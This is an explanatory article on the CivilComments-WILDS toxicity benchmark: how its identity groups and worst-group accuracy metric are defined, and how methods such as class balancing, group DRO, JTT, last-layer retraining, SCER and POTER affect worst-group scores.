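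Jigsaw then paid crowd workers to rate all 1.8 million comments for toxicity. For 450,000 of the comments, workers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by choosing from a list. Borkan and colleagues point out that people can recognize references that contain no identity word, for example when a comment discusses same-sex marriage or describes atheists without using the term. To avoid paying for many comments without identity references, Jigsaw used a model to preselect some of the 450,000. The comments with identity labels are therefore not a random sample of the corpus, and probably mention identities more often than the rest.

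Jigsaw used the data for a competition on Kaggle, a machine learning contest website. Entrants had to detect toxicity without penalizing comments for mentioning an identity. More than 3,000 teams took part, according to Jigsaw slides published by Data Council. Koh and colleagues built CivilComments-WILDS from the comments with identity labels, leaving out about 1.5 million that had only toxicity labels.

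### Labels and splits

CivilComments-WILDS contains 448,000 comments. Koh and colleagues label a comment toxic if a majority of its annotators called it toxic, and use the same majority rule to decide whether it mentions an identity. They report at least ten annotators per comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI that detects toxic comments* instead reports 3 to 10 for most comments and up to thousands for some. The difference matters for borderline comments, because one annotator can easily change the majority when there are only three. The competition data records the number of annotators for each comment, so researchers can check how often this could happen.

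Koh and colleagues randomly assigned whole news articles, with all their comments, to the training, validation or test set. Comments on one article tend to discuss the same people and quote one another, so a classifier trained on half of a thread would have an advantage on the other half. The split gives 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. The test set covers three times as many articles as the competition's, which makes the accuracy estimates for small groups more precise.

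Random assignment also gives each set roughly the same mix of sites, dates and identities. Average test accuracy is therefore an in-distribution score, and the shift appears only when researchers measure accuracy for each group separately.

### Eight identities and sixteen groups

The eight identities are male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Koh and colleagues merged some of the competition's categories to get enough comments for each identity. For example, LGBTQ combines five categories of gender and sexual orientation, and "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and any remaining religion. They then divided the comments about each identity into toxic and non-toxic, which gives 16 groups.

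The division by label is necessary because two identities can have the same accuracy but opposite errors. Suppose that 1,000 comments mention identity A, 1,000 mention identity B, and 200 of each are toxic. For A, the classifier misses 10 toxic comments and flags 90 harmless ones. For B, it misses 90 toxic comments and flags 10 harmless ones. It is right on 90% of the comments in both cases, but people discussing A have nine times as many harmless comments flagged, while the classifier misses almost half of the toxic comments about B. Four groups reveal the difference:

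| Identity | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| A | 88.75% | 95% |
| B | 98.75% | 55% |

The worst-group accuracy is 55%. Accuracy on a toxic group is the same as recall, and accuracy on a non-toxic group is one minus the false positive rate, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these values across all identities.

The groups overlap. For example, the non-toxic comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" counts in two groups. Many comments belong to none, such as an insult about someone's writing that mentions no identity. The 16 groups in the test set add up to 71,854 comments, even when comments in several groups are counted more than once. At least 61,928 test comments, or 46%, are in no group and so cannot affect the worst-group score.

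A classifier may use the identity labels during training but receives only the text at test time. This matches ordinary use because a news site can pay annotators to label a training set but not every incoming comment.

### Why the score differs from the competition's

The competition used a composite of several AUCs, which do not require a threshold. Borkan and colleagues had proposed three for each identity:

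- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and non-toxic comments that mention the identity. It is low if the classifier can't tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (for "background positive, subgroup negative") compares non-toxic comments that mention the identity with toxic comments that don't. It is low if harmless mentions get high scores.
- BNSP AUC (for "background negative, subgroup positive") compares toxic comments that mention the identity with non-toxic comments that don't. It is low if toxic mentions get low scores.

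MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle competitions that OpenAI uses to test AI agents, includes code for the composite. Write $A$ for the AUC on all comments, $n$ for the number of identities, and $a_{k,i}$ for the *k*-th kind of AUC on identity *i*. The score is

$$\frac{1}{4}A + \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{k,i}^{-5}\right)^{-1/5}.$$

The power of −5 gives low values more influence than they have in an ordinary average. For example, if seven identities have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.92 and the generalized mean is 0.88. This is still much closer to 0.95 than to 0.70, so a classifier could get a high score while doing poorly on one identity.

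Koh and colleagues replaced the composite with worst-group accuracy after talking to the creators of the original dataset. They mainly wanted a simpler metric, but they also object that subgroup AUC can mislead because it assumes a separate threshold for every identity. Dixon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical classifier that gives inflated scores to all comments containing the word "short". Its AUC is 0.93 on those comments and also on comments containing "tall" or "average", because it ranks the comments within each set well. Its AUC on all the comments together is 0.79, because many harmless comments with "short" score higher than toxic comments without it.

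This objection doesn't apply to BPSN and BNSP AUC, which would reveal the inflated scores because they compare comments that mention an identity with those that don't. The better argument for worst-group accuracy is that it is simpler to interpret. A value of 56% means that the classifier is wrong on 44% of the comments in one group, while a composite score of 0.90 has no such direct meaning.

However, the simpler score has the disadvantage of depending on the threshold. A classifier that ranks comments well but flags too few will get a low worst-group accuracy. Lowering its threshold may raise that score without retraining, while the competition's composite would stay the same.

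### Computing a worst-group score

The next table shows the size of each group in the test set and one classifier's accuracies, averaged over five training runs. Koh and colleagues trained the classifier with a form of group DRO that balances the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments.

| Identity mentioned | Non-toxic comments | Toxic comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic | Accuracy on toxic |
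|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12,092 | 2,203 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Female | 14,179 | 2,270 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| LGBTQ | 3,210 | 1,216 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| Christian | 12,101 | 1,260 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Muslim | 5,355 | 1,627 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Other religions | 2,980 | 520 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Black | 3,335 | 1,537 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |
| White | 5,723 | 2,246 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |

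The worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the 16 accuracies, 69.2%, for toxic comments that mention Christians. Koh and colleagues report 69.1% because they take the lowest accuracy in each of the five runs and then average those. Their figure can only be equal or lower, since the worst group may differ between runs.

The worst-group score in this example depends on 1,260 comments, less than 1% of the test set. The classifier catches about 872 of them. If it caught 40 more and nothing else changed, its accuracy on these comments would rise to 72.4%, and toxic comments about other religions would become the worst group, at 72.0%. The worst-group score would rise by 2.8 points and average accuracy by 0.03 points.

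The non-toxic column shows the problem that Dixon and colleagues described. The classifier flags 28% of harmless comments that mention Black people, but only 7% of those that mention Christians. The eight identities rank in the same order by this false positive rate as by their share of toxic comments, except for male and other religions. A classifier that treats mentions of identities as signs of toxicity would produce this pattern. A similar pattern could also arise if harmless comments about some identities are closer to the borderline, for example because they come from angrier discussions.

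### The standard classifier and some trivial ones

For the standard result, Koh and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT with ERM. They repeated the training five times because accuracy on small groups varies between runs. Average accuracy was 92.2% (standard deviation 0.1 points), and worst-group accuracy was 56.0% (standard deviation 3.6 points).

The classifier correctly labeled 57.4% of toxic comments that mention other religions. It was also less accurate on toxic comments overall than on non-toxic ones. The low worst-group score therefore seems to come mainly from toxic comments that the classifier missed, although the original concern behind the benchmark was that classifiers flag harmless comments for mentioning an identity.

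ERM minimizes the average loss over all training comments, and even large errors on a small group barely change that average. The training set has about the same proportions as the test set, so it contains roughly 1,050 toxic comments about other religions, or 0.4% of the total.

A program that labels every comment "non-toxic" would have an average accuracy of 92.0%, almost the same as DistilBERT's, if 8% of comments are toxic, as in the full corpus. The toxic share is probably higher in CivilComments-WILDS, because comments that mention identities are more often toxic. At 11%, the program would score 89%, still only about 3 points below DistilBERT. Its worst-group accuracy, however, would be 0%, because it gets every toxic comment wrong. Labeling every comment "toxic" would also give a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

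If a program flags each comment with probability *p*, without reading it, its expected accuracy is *p* on every toxic group and 1 − *p* on every non-toxic group. The lower of the two is highest at *p* = 0.5, so guessing gets at best about 50% on the worst group. DistilBERT with standard training gets 56.0%, only 6 points above chance, although its average accuracy is 42 points above chance. A classifier could raise its worst-group accuracy by flagging more comments, even if it ranked them no better by toxicity.

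### Platforms, years and authors

Every comment in CivilComments-WILDS came through the same plug-in, and Jigsaw's annotators labelled them all under one set of guidelines. The training and test sets contain comments on different articles, so a classifier can't rely on recognizing a particular discussion. But both sets include comments from the same news sites, and probably the same users, so the benchmark doesn't penalize a classifier for relying on habits of these sites' commenters that don't exist elsewhere.

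The benchmark does not test change over time either. Koh and colleagues note that online discussion changes quickly, but say they do not study this shift. The data would be poorly suited to studying it because most of the comments date from a single year, so splitting them by date would leave little time between the training and test comments.

The groups also leave out some identities. Black and White are the only racial groups, although Jigsaw's annotators recorded mentions of Latinos and other races. Koh and colleagues dropped mental illness because they had too few comments to estimate accuracy reliably, though accuracy on those comments seemed higher than on the other groups. They did not score combinations of identities, such as Black women, for the same reason. A comment about Black women counts in both the Black and female groups, so a classifier could do badly on such comments and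 still do well on both groups.

CivilComments-WILDS groups comments by the identities they mention, not by their authors. This allows testing on anonymous comments, but it cannot detect unequal treatment of authors. For example, a harmless comment about football in African-American English belongs to no group if it mentions none of the eight identities, so a classifier could flag every such comment as toxic without changing its worst-group accuracy.

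## Training methods that raise worst-group accuracy

Standard training reaches 56.0% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments-WILDS, and several other training methods raise this to about 70%. Most of the gain comes from giving toxic comments more weight during training, which requires no identity labels. Methods that also use identity labels usually add a few points at most.

The score also depends on how researchers define the groups. Koh and colleagues score all 16 groups, but many later studies merge the eight identities into one category for comments that mention any of them, which leaves four groups. A merged group averages over easy and difficult identities, so scores on four groups tend to be higher and aren't comparable with scores on 16.

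### Class balancing

Standard training weights the two classes by their share of the data. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, counted 30,515 toxic comments among the 269,038 in the training set, or 11.3%, so non-toxic comments dominate the average loss. Class balancing instead minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{toxic}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L_{\text{non-toxic}},$$

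where each $L$ is the average loss on one class. A toxic comment then counts 7.8 times as much as a non-toxic one. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compare three ways of doing this:

- Upsampling draws toxic comments more often, so that each training batch contains equal numbers of both classes on average.
- Upweighting draws comments at their natural rate but multiplies the loss on each toxic comment by 7.8.
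- Subsetting discards non-toxic comments at random until the classes are the same size.

When Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT with upsampling, worst-group accuracy on the 16 groups rose from 56.0% to 69.2%, while average accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.8%. They used no identity labels in training, but they used the validation set's identity labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

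Class balancing has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores equal the true probabilities that comments are toxic. Balancing multiplies the odds of toxicity by 7.8, so a comment with an 11.3% chance of being toxic in the original data gets a score of 0.5. The balanced classifier therefore flags every comment that is more likely than average to be toxic. Koh and colleagues did not report how the standard classifier performs at a lower threshold, so it is unclear how much of the 13-point gain required retraining.

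Balancing the classes does not remove the association between identity mentions and toxicity. It raises the share of toxic comments from 32% to 78% among those that mention Black people and from 9% to 45% among those that mention Christians, so a mention of Black people remains a misleading cue for toxicity.

### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss on whichever group is currently worst. It needs to know the group of every training comment. Write $L_g(f)$ for the average loss of classifier $f$ on group $g$, and $q_g$ for the group's weight, where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The objective is

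$$\min_f \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(f).$$

In practice, the weights move gradually towards the group with the highest loss. At each step, the algorithm computes the loss on every group and updates the weights by

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}},$$

where $\eta$ controls how fast they change. It then adjusts the classifier to reduce the newly weighted loss.

Suppose there are only two groups, which start with equal weights, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the value that Idrissi and colleagues used. The classifier does well on harmless comments about Christians and badly on toxic comments about other religions:

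| | Harmless, Christian | Toxic, other religions |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Old weight | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Old weight × $e^{0.1 \times \text{loss}}$ | 0.510 | 0.564 |
| New weight, after dividing by the sum | 0.475 | 0.525 |

The weighted loss is now 0.475 × 0.2 + 0.525 × 1.2 = 0.725, up from 0.70, and the toxic group influences the next adjustment slightly more. If the losses did not change, its weight would reach 0.73 after ten steps. As the classifier improves on the toxic group, the gap between the losses shrinks and the weights change more slowly. Balancing, by contrast, sets each group's weight by its size, even if the classifier already does well on it.

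The 16 groups of CivilComments-WILDS overlap, but group DRO requires every comment to belong to exactly one group. Koh and colleagues therefore tried other divisions, including one into the two classes and one into four groups based on class and whether the comment mentions Black people. They chose this identity because non-toxic comments mentioning it had the lowest accuracy after training with the two classes as groups. The table gives their results for DistilBERT on the 16 test groups, with standard deviations over five training runs.

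| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ERM) | None | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
| Equal sampling | Two classes | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Two classes | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Equal sampling | Class and Black | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| CORAL | Class and Black | 88.7% | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM | Class and Black | 88.8% | 66.3% (2.1) |
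| Group DRO | Class and Black | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

The best score, 70.0%, is only 0.8 points above class balancing, less than the variation between runs. Group DRO with four groups did slightly better on comments about Black people but worse on some others, such as harmless comments about LGBTQ people. A version with 512 groups, for every combination of class and identities, performed about the same.

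Sampling equally from the four groups did worse than sampling equally from the two classes. Fewer than 4% of the training comments mention Black people, but sampling equally from the four groups makes these comments half of the examples used in training. Other comments, including those about the seven other identities, therefore make up a much smaller share.

### CORAL and IRM

CORAL and IRM add a penalty to the training loss to make the model behave similarly across domains. Researchers designed them for other kinds of shift, but Koh and colleagues tested them on CivilComments-WILDS, treating the four groups as domains.

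CORAL penalizes differences between the features that the model computes for each domain. The features are the numbers that the last layer receives as input. If domain $d$ has mean features $\mu_d$ and covariance matrix $C_d$, the objective has the form

$$L + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \left( \lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'} \rVert^2 \right),$$

where $L$ is the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

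IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, penalizes features for which different domains would need different last layers. Its usual implementation checks whether multiplying the model's outputs by a number $w$ would reduce the loss in any one domain:

$$L + \lambda \sum_d \left( \frac{\partial L_d(w)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1} \right)^2 .$$

If the derivative is zero, making the outputs slightly more or less extreme would not help in that domain. The penalty is therefore small only when the same last layer suits every domain.

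Sampling equally from the four groups raises worst-group accuracy by about 10 points over standard training. The CORAL and IRM implementations also sample this way, and they do no better than equal sampling without a penalty. The CORAL penalty lowered the score by 0.6 points and the IRM penalty raised it by 0.1, both well within the variation between runs. When Koh and colleagues tuned the penalty strength, they selected the lowest value they had tried for each method.

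The choice of domains may explain why stronger penalties did not help. Each of the four domains contains only toxic or only non-toxic comments, so CORAL pushes the model to compute similar features for both classes, which makes the classes harder to tell apart. IRM has a similar problem, because the best classifier for a domain of toxic comments flags everything.

### Finding neglected comments without group labels

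Identity labels are expensive, so several methods look for comments that the model handles badly and give those more weight. CVaR DRO, named after the conditional value at risk in finance, minimizes the average loss on the hardest fraction $\alpha$ of the $n$ training comments:

$$\min_f \max_{|S| = \alpha n} \frac{1}{\alpha n} \sum_{i \in S} \ell_i(f),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on comment $i$ and $S$ is any set of $\alpha n$ comments. No group of that size or larger can have a higher average loss than the hardest comments do, so a low value protects all such groups, including ones that nobody has labelled.

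This guarantee is difficult to use for small groups. Toxic comments about other religions make up about 0.4% of the training set. To protect a group of that size directly, CVaR DRO would have to train on only the thousand or so hardest comments at any time, and many of these would probably be ambiguous or mislabelled. A larger $\alpha$ avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee for small groups.

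Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a standard classifier for one or two passes over the data, collects the training comments it gets wrong, and adds extra copies of them to the training set. It selects these comments only once, then trains a new classifier on the enlarged set. Idrissi and colleagues tried between 4 and 100 copies. JTT uses no group labels in training, but uses those in the validation set to choose the number of copies and the length of the first training run.

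On CivilComments, JTT probably acts much like class balancing. The standard classifier misclassifies toxic comments more often than non-toxic ones, so duplicating the comments it misclassifies increases the share of toxic comments in the training data.

### How far simple balancing goes

Idrissi and colleagues compared simple balancing with JTT and group DRO. For each method, they fine-tuned BERT with 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and chose the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. For group balancing, they defined four groups by class and by whether the comment mentions any of the eight identities.

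| Method | Group labels in training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (ERM) | No | 61.3% ± 2.0 |
| Class subsetting | No | 51.2% ± 3.0 |
| Class upsampling | No | 67.5% ± 0.6 |
| JTT | No | 67.8% ± 1.6 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% ± 1.2 |
| Group subsetting | Yes | 71.8% ± 1.4 |
| Group upsampling | Yes | 72.0% ± 1.9 |

The paper is unclear about whether its test scores use four groups or 16. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) list it among the four-group studies, but its scores are closer to those that other researchers report on 16 groups.

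Class upsampling matched the worst-group accuracy of JTT, which took almost twice as long to train. The three methods that use group labels did not differ significantly. One of them, group subsetting, cuts all four groups to the size of the smallest, 12,731 comments. It did as well as the other two with only 50,924 comments, a fifth of the training set, so the extra comments from the larger groups apparently did little for the worst group.

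With the four groups balanced, half of the comments that mention an identity are toxic, as are half of those that don't. But the share would still vary by identity, from about 35% of comments about Christians to about 70% of comments about Black people. This may be one reason why group labels gained only about 4 points over class upsampling.

Simple balancing does worse than complex methods on some datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, group DRO scored 78.0% and group upsampling 69.6%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the misleading cue, negation words such as "never", affects only a small part of the data, so the strong correction from balancing does more harm than good.

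Group labels mattered more in the validation set than in training. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, averaged over their four datasets. Class upsampling was especially sensitive to settings on CivilComments, where its five best combinations scored between 52.6% and 68.3%, while the five best for group upsampling were within a point of one another. A developer who balances classes without checking accuracy by group may get much less than the published gain.

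### Retraining only the last layer

A text classifier such as BERT turns each comment into a list of features, and its last layer computes a score as a weighted sum of those features. A model trained in the standard way may learn good features for recognizing insults but give too much weight to features for identity mentions. If so, changing the last layer is enough to correct the problem.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains the whole model in the standard way, then freezes every layer except the last. It trains a new last layer on held-out comments, with equal numbers from each group. Only these held-out comments need group labels. The second stage is fast because it adjusts few weights.

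LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested whether the held-out comments need group labels. They trained BERT on CivilComments, retrained the last layer on half of the validation set, and scored the model on four groups. The table also includes two earlier results they cite for comparison.

| Method | Group labels used | Worst-group accuracy |
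|---|---|---|
| Whole model, class upsampling | None | 61.4% ± 0.7 |
| Last layer, no balancing | None | 57.6% ± 4.2 |
| Last layer, class upsampling | None | 80.4% ± 0.8 |
| Last layer, group upsampling (DFR) | Held-out and validation | 81.8% ± 1.6 |
| Whole model, class upsampling, early stopping (earlier research) | Validation | 78.9% ± 1.0 |
| Whole model, group DRO, early stopping (earlier research) | Training and validation | 80.4% |

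Retraining the last layer with balanced classes came within 1.4 points of DFR without group labels. The researchers then tried it without extra data, training the model on 95% of the training data with class balancing and retraining the last layer on the remaining 5%. On CivilComments and two image datasets, this raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced training on all the data. They called the gain a "free lunch" and could not explain it, since both parts of the data had the same mix of groups.

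Selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) adjusts a model's existing last layer on a small set of chosen comments. One version uses comments for which the finished model's predictions differ from those of a copy saved earlier in training, and it reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. Choosing the model's worst mistakes, as JTT does, gave only 62.7%, perhaps because many of these comments are mislabelled or too hard to learn from. However, a small random sample of comments with balanced classes did as well as any selection method, at 80.5%.

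That result suggests that the improvement on CivilComments may come largely from moving the classification threshold. Retraining can change the constant that the last layer adds to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. A random, class-balanced sample would be enough to set this constant. LaBonte and colleagues did not compare retraining with changing the threshold alone, so it is unknown how much reweighting the features contributes.

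### When the way of balancing matters

The "free lunch" looks large partly because the starting model was poor. Training the whole model with class upsampling gave 61.4% worst-group accuracy in the 2023 experiments, while the earlier result with the same kind of balancing and early stopping was 78.9%. LaBonte and colleagues (2024) traced this difference to long training. They trained BERT on CivilComments until it fitted the training data almost perfectly and tracked worst-group accuracy on four groups. With upsampling or upweighting, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training to about the level of a model trained without balancing.

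The model may overfit to the repeated toxic comments. One pass over the upsampled data includes each toxic comment 4.4 times on average and omits many non-toxic comments, so the model can learn to recognize individual toxic comments instead of the features they share. Stopping early appears to prevent the collapse, but the stopping point needs careful tuning.

Subsetting avoids the repetition by discarding data. LaBonte and colleagues found that it works well unless the larger class contains a small group, which subsetting makes even smaller. CivilComments doesn't have this problem when it is divided into four groups, because 38% of the non-toxic comments mention an identity. It does with 16 groups, because only about 6,000 non-toxic training comments mention other religions, and subsetting would leave fewer than 800. This may be why class subsetting scored only 51.2% when Idrissi and colleagues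 tested it. They advise against using it.

LaBonte and colleagues also combined subsetting with upsampling. They discarded non-toxic comments until there were three for each toxic one, then upsampled the toxic comments to balance the classes. Training repeats each toxic comment less often than with full upsampling and keeps three times as many non-toxic comments as with subsetting alone. This reached 77.6% on the four groups, more than upsampling, upweighting or subsetting alone. They could choose the three-to-one ratio without group labels because it also gave the best validation accuracy on the worse of the two classes.

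How the classes are balanced also affects whether larger models help. Across five sizes of BERT, worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size when class balancing was suitable. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable kind, larger models did no better or did worse, and this effect was most severe on CivilComments.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, then returned to the unexplained gain from retraining the last layer. They found no strong evidence of neural collapse, in which a model's features for all training examples of a class shrink towards a single point, within the usual length of training on any of their four datasets. They had first suspected that retraining on comments the model had not seen might help by undoing the damage from this collapse.

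Their second explanation was group balance. They varied the ratio of the smaller to the larger group within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the main training data and the held-out data. They kept the classes balanced and the amounts of data fixed. Retraining the last layer helped only when the groups were more balanced in the held-out data than in the main training data, and it hurt when they were less balanced. On CivilComments, a model with a retrained last layer scored almost the same as one trained entirely on data with the held-out ratio.

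Without class balancing, retraining on data with the original mix did not improve on standard training. Hill and colleagues conclude that the earlier gain on CivilComments came largely from repairing a model that upsampling had damaged. This explanation may be incomplete, because a few combinations, such as upsampling for the whole model followed by subsetting for the last layer, still did slightly better than every model without retraining.

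Retraining only the last layer remains useful because it takes little compute. A site with an existing classifier can balance a few thousand held-out comments and retrain that layer, which gives about the same worst-group accuracy as balancing the full training set and retraining the whole model. The balancing method also matters. When Hill and colleagues trained whole models with balanced groups instead of balanced classes, upsampling and upweighting caused the same collapse on CivilComments.

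### Adding comments without labels

Koh and colleagues left comments without identity labels out of the benchmark, but suggested predicting the missing identities and then applying group DRO. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 1,551,515 of these comments but withheld their toxicity labels to test whether methods can learn from text alone.

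Researchers have tried two ways of training on unlabelled comments. In pseudo-labelling, the classifier labels the comments itself and trains on the labels it is confident about. In masked language modelling, the model learns to fill in hidden words in the comments before it learns to detect toxicity. Neither method clearly improved worst-group accuracy.

With pseudo-labelling, a classifier that misses toxic comments about a religion will label similar new comments as harmless and then train on those wrong labels. The new comments also come from the same websites as the original labelled ones, so they contain few kinds of language that the model has not already seen.

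### Embedding penalties and optimal transport

More recent methods use more detailed information than group sizes or losses. Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization (SCER), which Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, adds two terms to group DRO. It first computes the average features of each group. The difference between groups with the same label but different identities gives a "spurious" direction, $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments about the same identity gives a "core" direction, $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The objective is

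$$L_{\text{group DRO}} + \lambda_s\, c(\beta, \Delta_{\text{spur}}) \lVert \Delta_{\text{spur}} \rVert - \lambda_c\, c(\beta, \Delta_{\text{core}}) \lVert \Delta_{\text{core}} \rVert ,$$

where $\beta$ stands for the weights of the last layer, $c$ measures how closely they align with a direction, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_c$ set the strength of each term. The model is thus penalized for relying on features that separate identities and rewarded for relying on features that separate toxic from harmless comments. Unlike CORAL with the four groups above, SCER does not push the two classes together.

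SCER needs group labels for all training comments. With BERT and the groups from SubpopBench, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.0% ± 1.0 on CivilComments. In the same comparison, Group DRO reached 70.6% and plain resampling reached 73.3% ± 0.5, so SCER's added terms bring little or no improvement over resampling.

SCER may suit datasets with stronger misleading cues than CivilComments has. Its theoretical justification assumes that some groups are almost absent from the training data. The association between identity mentions and toxicity in CivilComments is much weaker than this assumption implies, since 16.4% of comments that mention an identity are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. On coloured digits whose colour predicts the label 99% of the time, SCER scored 56.0% and the next best method 47.5%.

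*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes POTER, which needs group labels only in the validation set and trains the classifier once. POTER builds a reference set from the validation comments, giving more weight to groups that are rare in training. It then compares the training set with this reference using optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another with the lowest total penalty. The penalty for moving weight between two comments is higher when their features are further apart. POTER does this separately for each class so that it can't match a toxic comment to a harmless one about the same identity.

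The calculation gives each training comment $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that comment had slightly more weight. Comments that resemble the reference set have low values. POTER then sets

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ controls how uneven the weights are, and trains a classifier on the weighted loss. Two comments in the same group can therefore get different weights, unlike with group balancing or group DRO.

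POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.0% on the 16 groups of CivilComments, with an average accuracy of 89.9%. Jo and colleagues list JTT at 69.3% and group DRO, which also uses group labels in training, at 69.0%. LEIA, which uses low-rank adaptation, reached 72.9%, and GIC, which infers the missing group labels, reached 72.5%. Like POTER, both need group labels only for validation. The highest of these scores is 3.7 points above the 69.2% that Koh and colleagues got from class balancing with DistilBERT.

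POTER's main advantage is its resistance to wrong labels. Methods that give more weight where losses are high, including JTT and group DRO, also give more weight to mislabelled examples. Jo and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, by flipping 30% of the training labels at random. Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 52.2%, and POTER from 90.9% to 85.3%. They did not run this test on comments. Annotators disagree most about borderline comments, so errors in toxicity labels are less random than these flips, and POTER might handle them less well.

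## What a worst-group score on CivilComments does and does not show

The original concern behind CivilComments-WILDS was that classifiers rely on identity mentions. A rise in worst-group accuracy can mean that a classifier relies less on them, or only that it flags more comments of every kind. Most of the published gains seem to come from flagging more comments.

### Class imbalance and misleading cues

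In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and sorted the datasets by the kind of shift they contain. Three kinds matter here:

- In a spurious correlation, an attribute such as an identity mention predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.
- In attribute imbalance, some attributes are much rarer than others.
- In class imbalance, one label is much rarer than the other.

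They class CivilComments as a case of attribute and class imbalance, not of spurious correlation.

The distinction comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose a comment consists of core features *c*, which determine whether it is toxic, and an identity mention *a*, which does not. The odds that it is toxic are then

$$\frac{P(c\mid \text{toxic})}{P(c\mid \text{non-toxic})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid \text{toxic}, c)}{P(a\mid \text{non-toxic}, c)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{non-toxic})} .$$

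A spurious correlation distorts the middle factor, and class imbalance distorts the last one. In the WILDS training set, the last factor is 1/7.8, so the rarity of toxic comments lowers the odds nearly eightfold for every comment. If we ignore the rest of the comment, we can roughly estimate the middle factor from the group sizes. It ranges from 0.8 for comments that mention Christians to 3.6 for comments that mention Black people. The true distortion is probably smaller, because some of the association reflects real abuse of these groups.

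By this estimate, class imbalance is the larger problem, but the identity cue is not negligible. Yang and colleagues measure the association between attribute and label on a scale from 0 to 1. CivilComments scores 0.02, compared with 0.67 for Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds.

The large gain from class balancing supports their classification. Balancing changes only the last factor, yet it raised DistilBERT's worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 69.2% in WILDS. In SubpopBench, weighting the two classes equally raised BERT's score from 63.2% to 69.9%, and weighting all 16 groups equally raised it to 72.5%. That additional 2.6-point gain may be overstated, because Yang and colleagues chose the settings by test-set accuracy when identity labels were available for training.

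But the gain doesn't show that the identity cue is harmless. After class balancing within group DRO, the classifier in WILDS still flagged 28% of non-toxic comments about Black people and 7% of those about Christians. Class imbalance may just be easier to correct than attribute imbalance. Across the datasets in SubpopBench, retraining the last layer on balanced data helped greatly with class imbalance but not at all with attribute imbalance.

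### What a higher score costs

When the training data lacks identity labels, group DRO in SubpopBench uses the two classes, toxic and harmless, as its groups. The table compares it with standard training. Yang and colleagues do not report what share of toxic comments and what share of harmless comments each classifier flags, but one can calculate both from average accuracy, balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on the two classes) and the share of toxic comments in the test set (17.9%).

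| Training, and how settings were chosen | Worst-group accuracy | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Precision | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, by worst group | 63.2% | 70% | 11% | 57.6% | 7.8 | 0.898 |
| Group DRO, by worst group | 69.5% | 77% | 16% | 52.0% | 12.3 | 0.899 |
| Group DRO, by worse class | 61.5% | 81% | 19% | 48.6% | 15.7 | 0.898 |

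The AUC barely changes, so group DRO ranks the comments about as well as standard training does. It mainly flags more of them. Lowering the standard classifier's threshold might therefore produce much the same gain, although the overall AUC could miss changes within particular groups.

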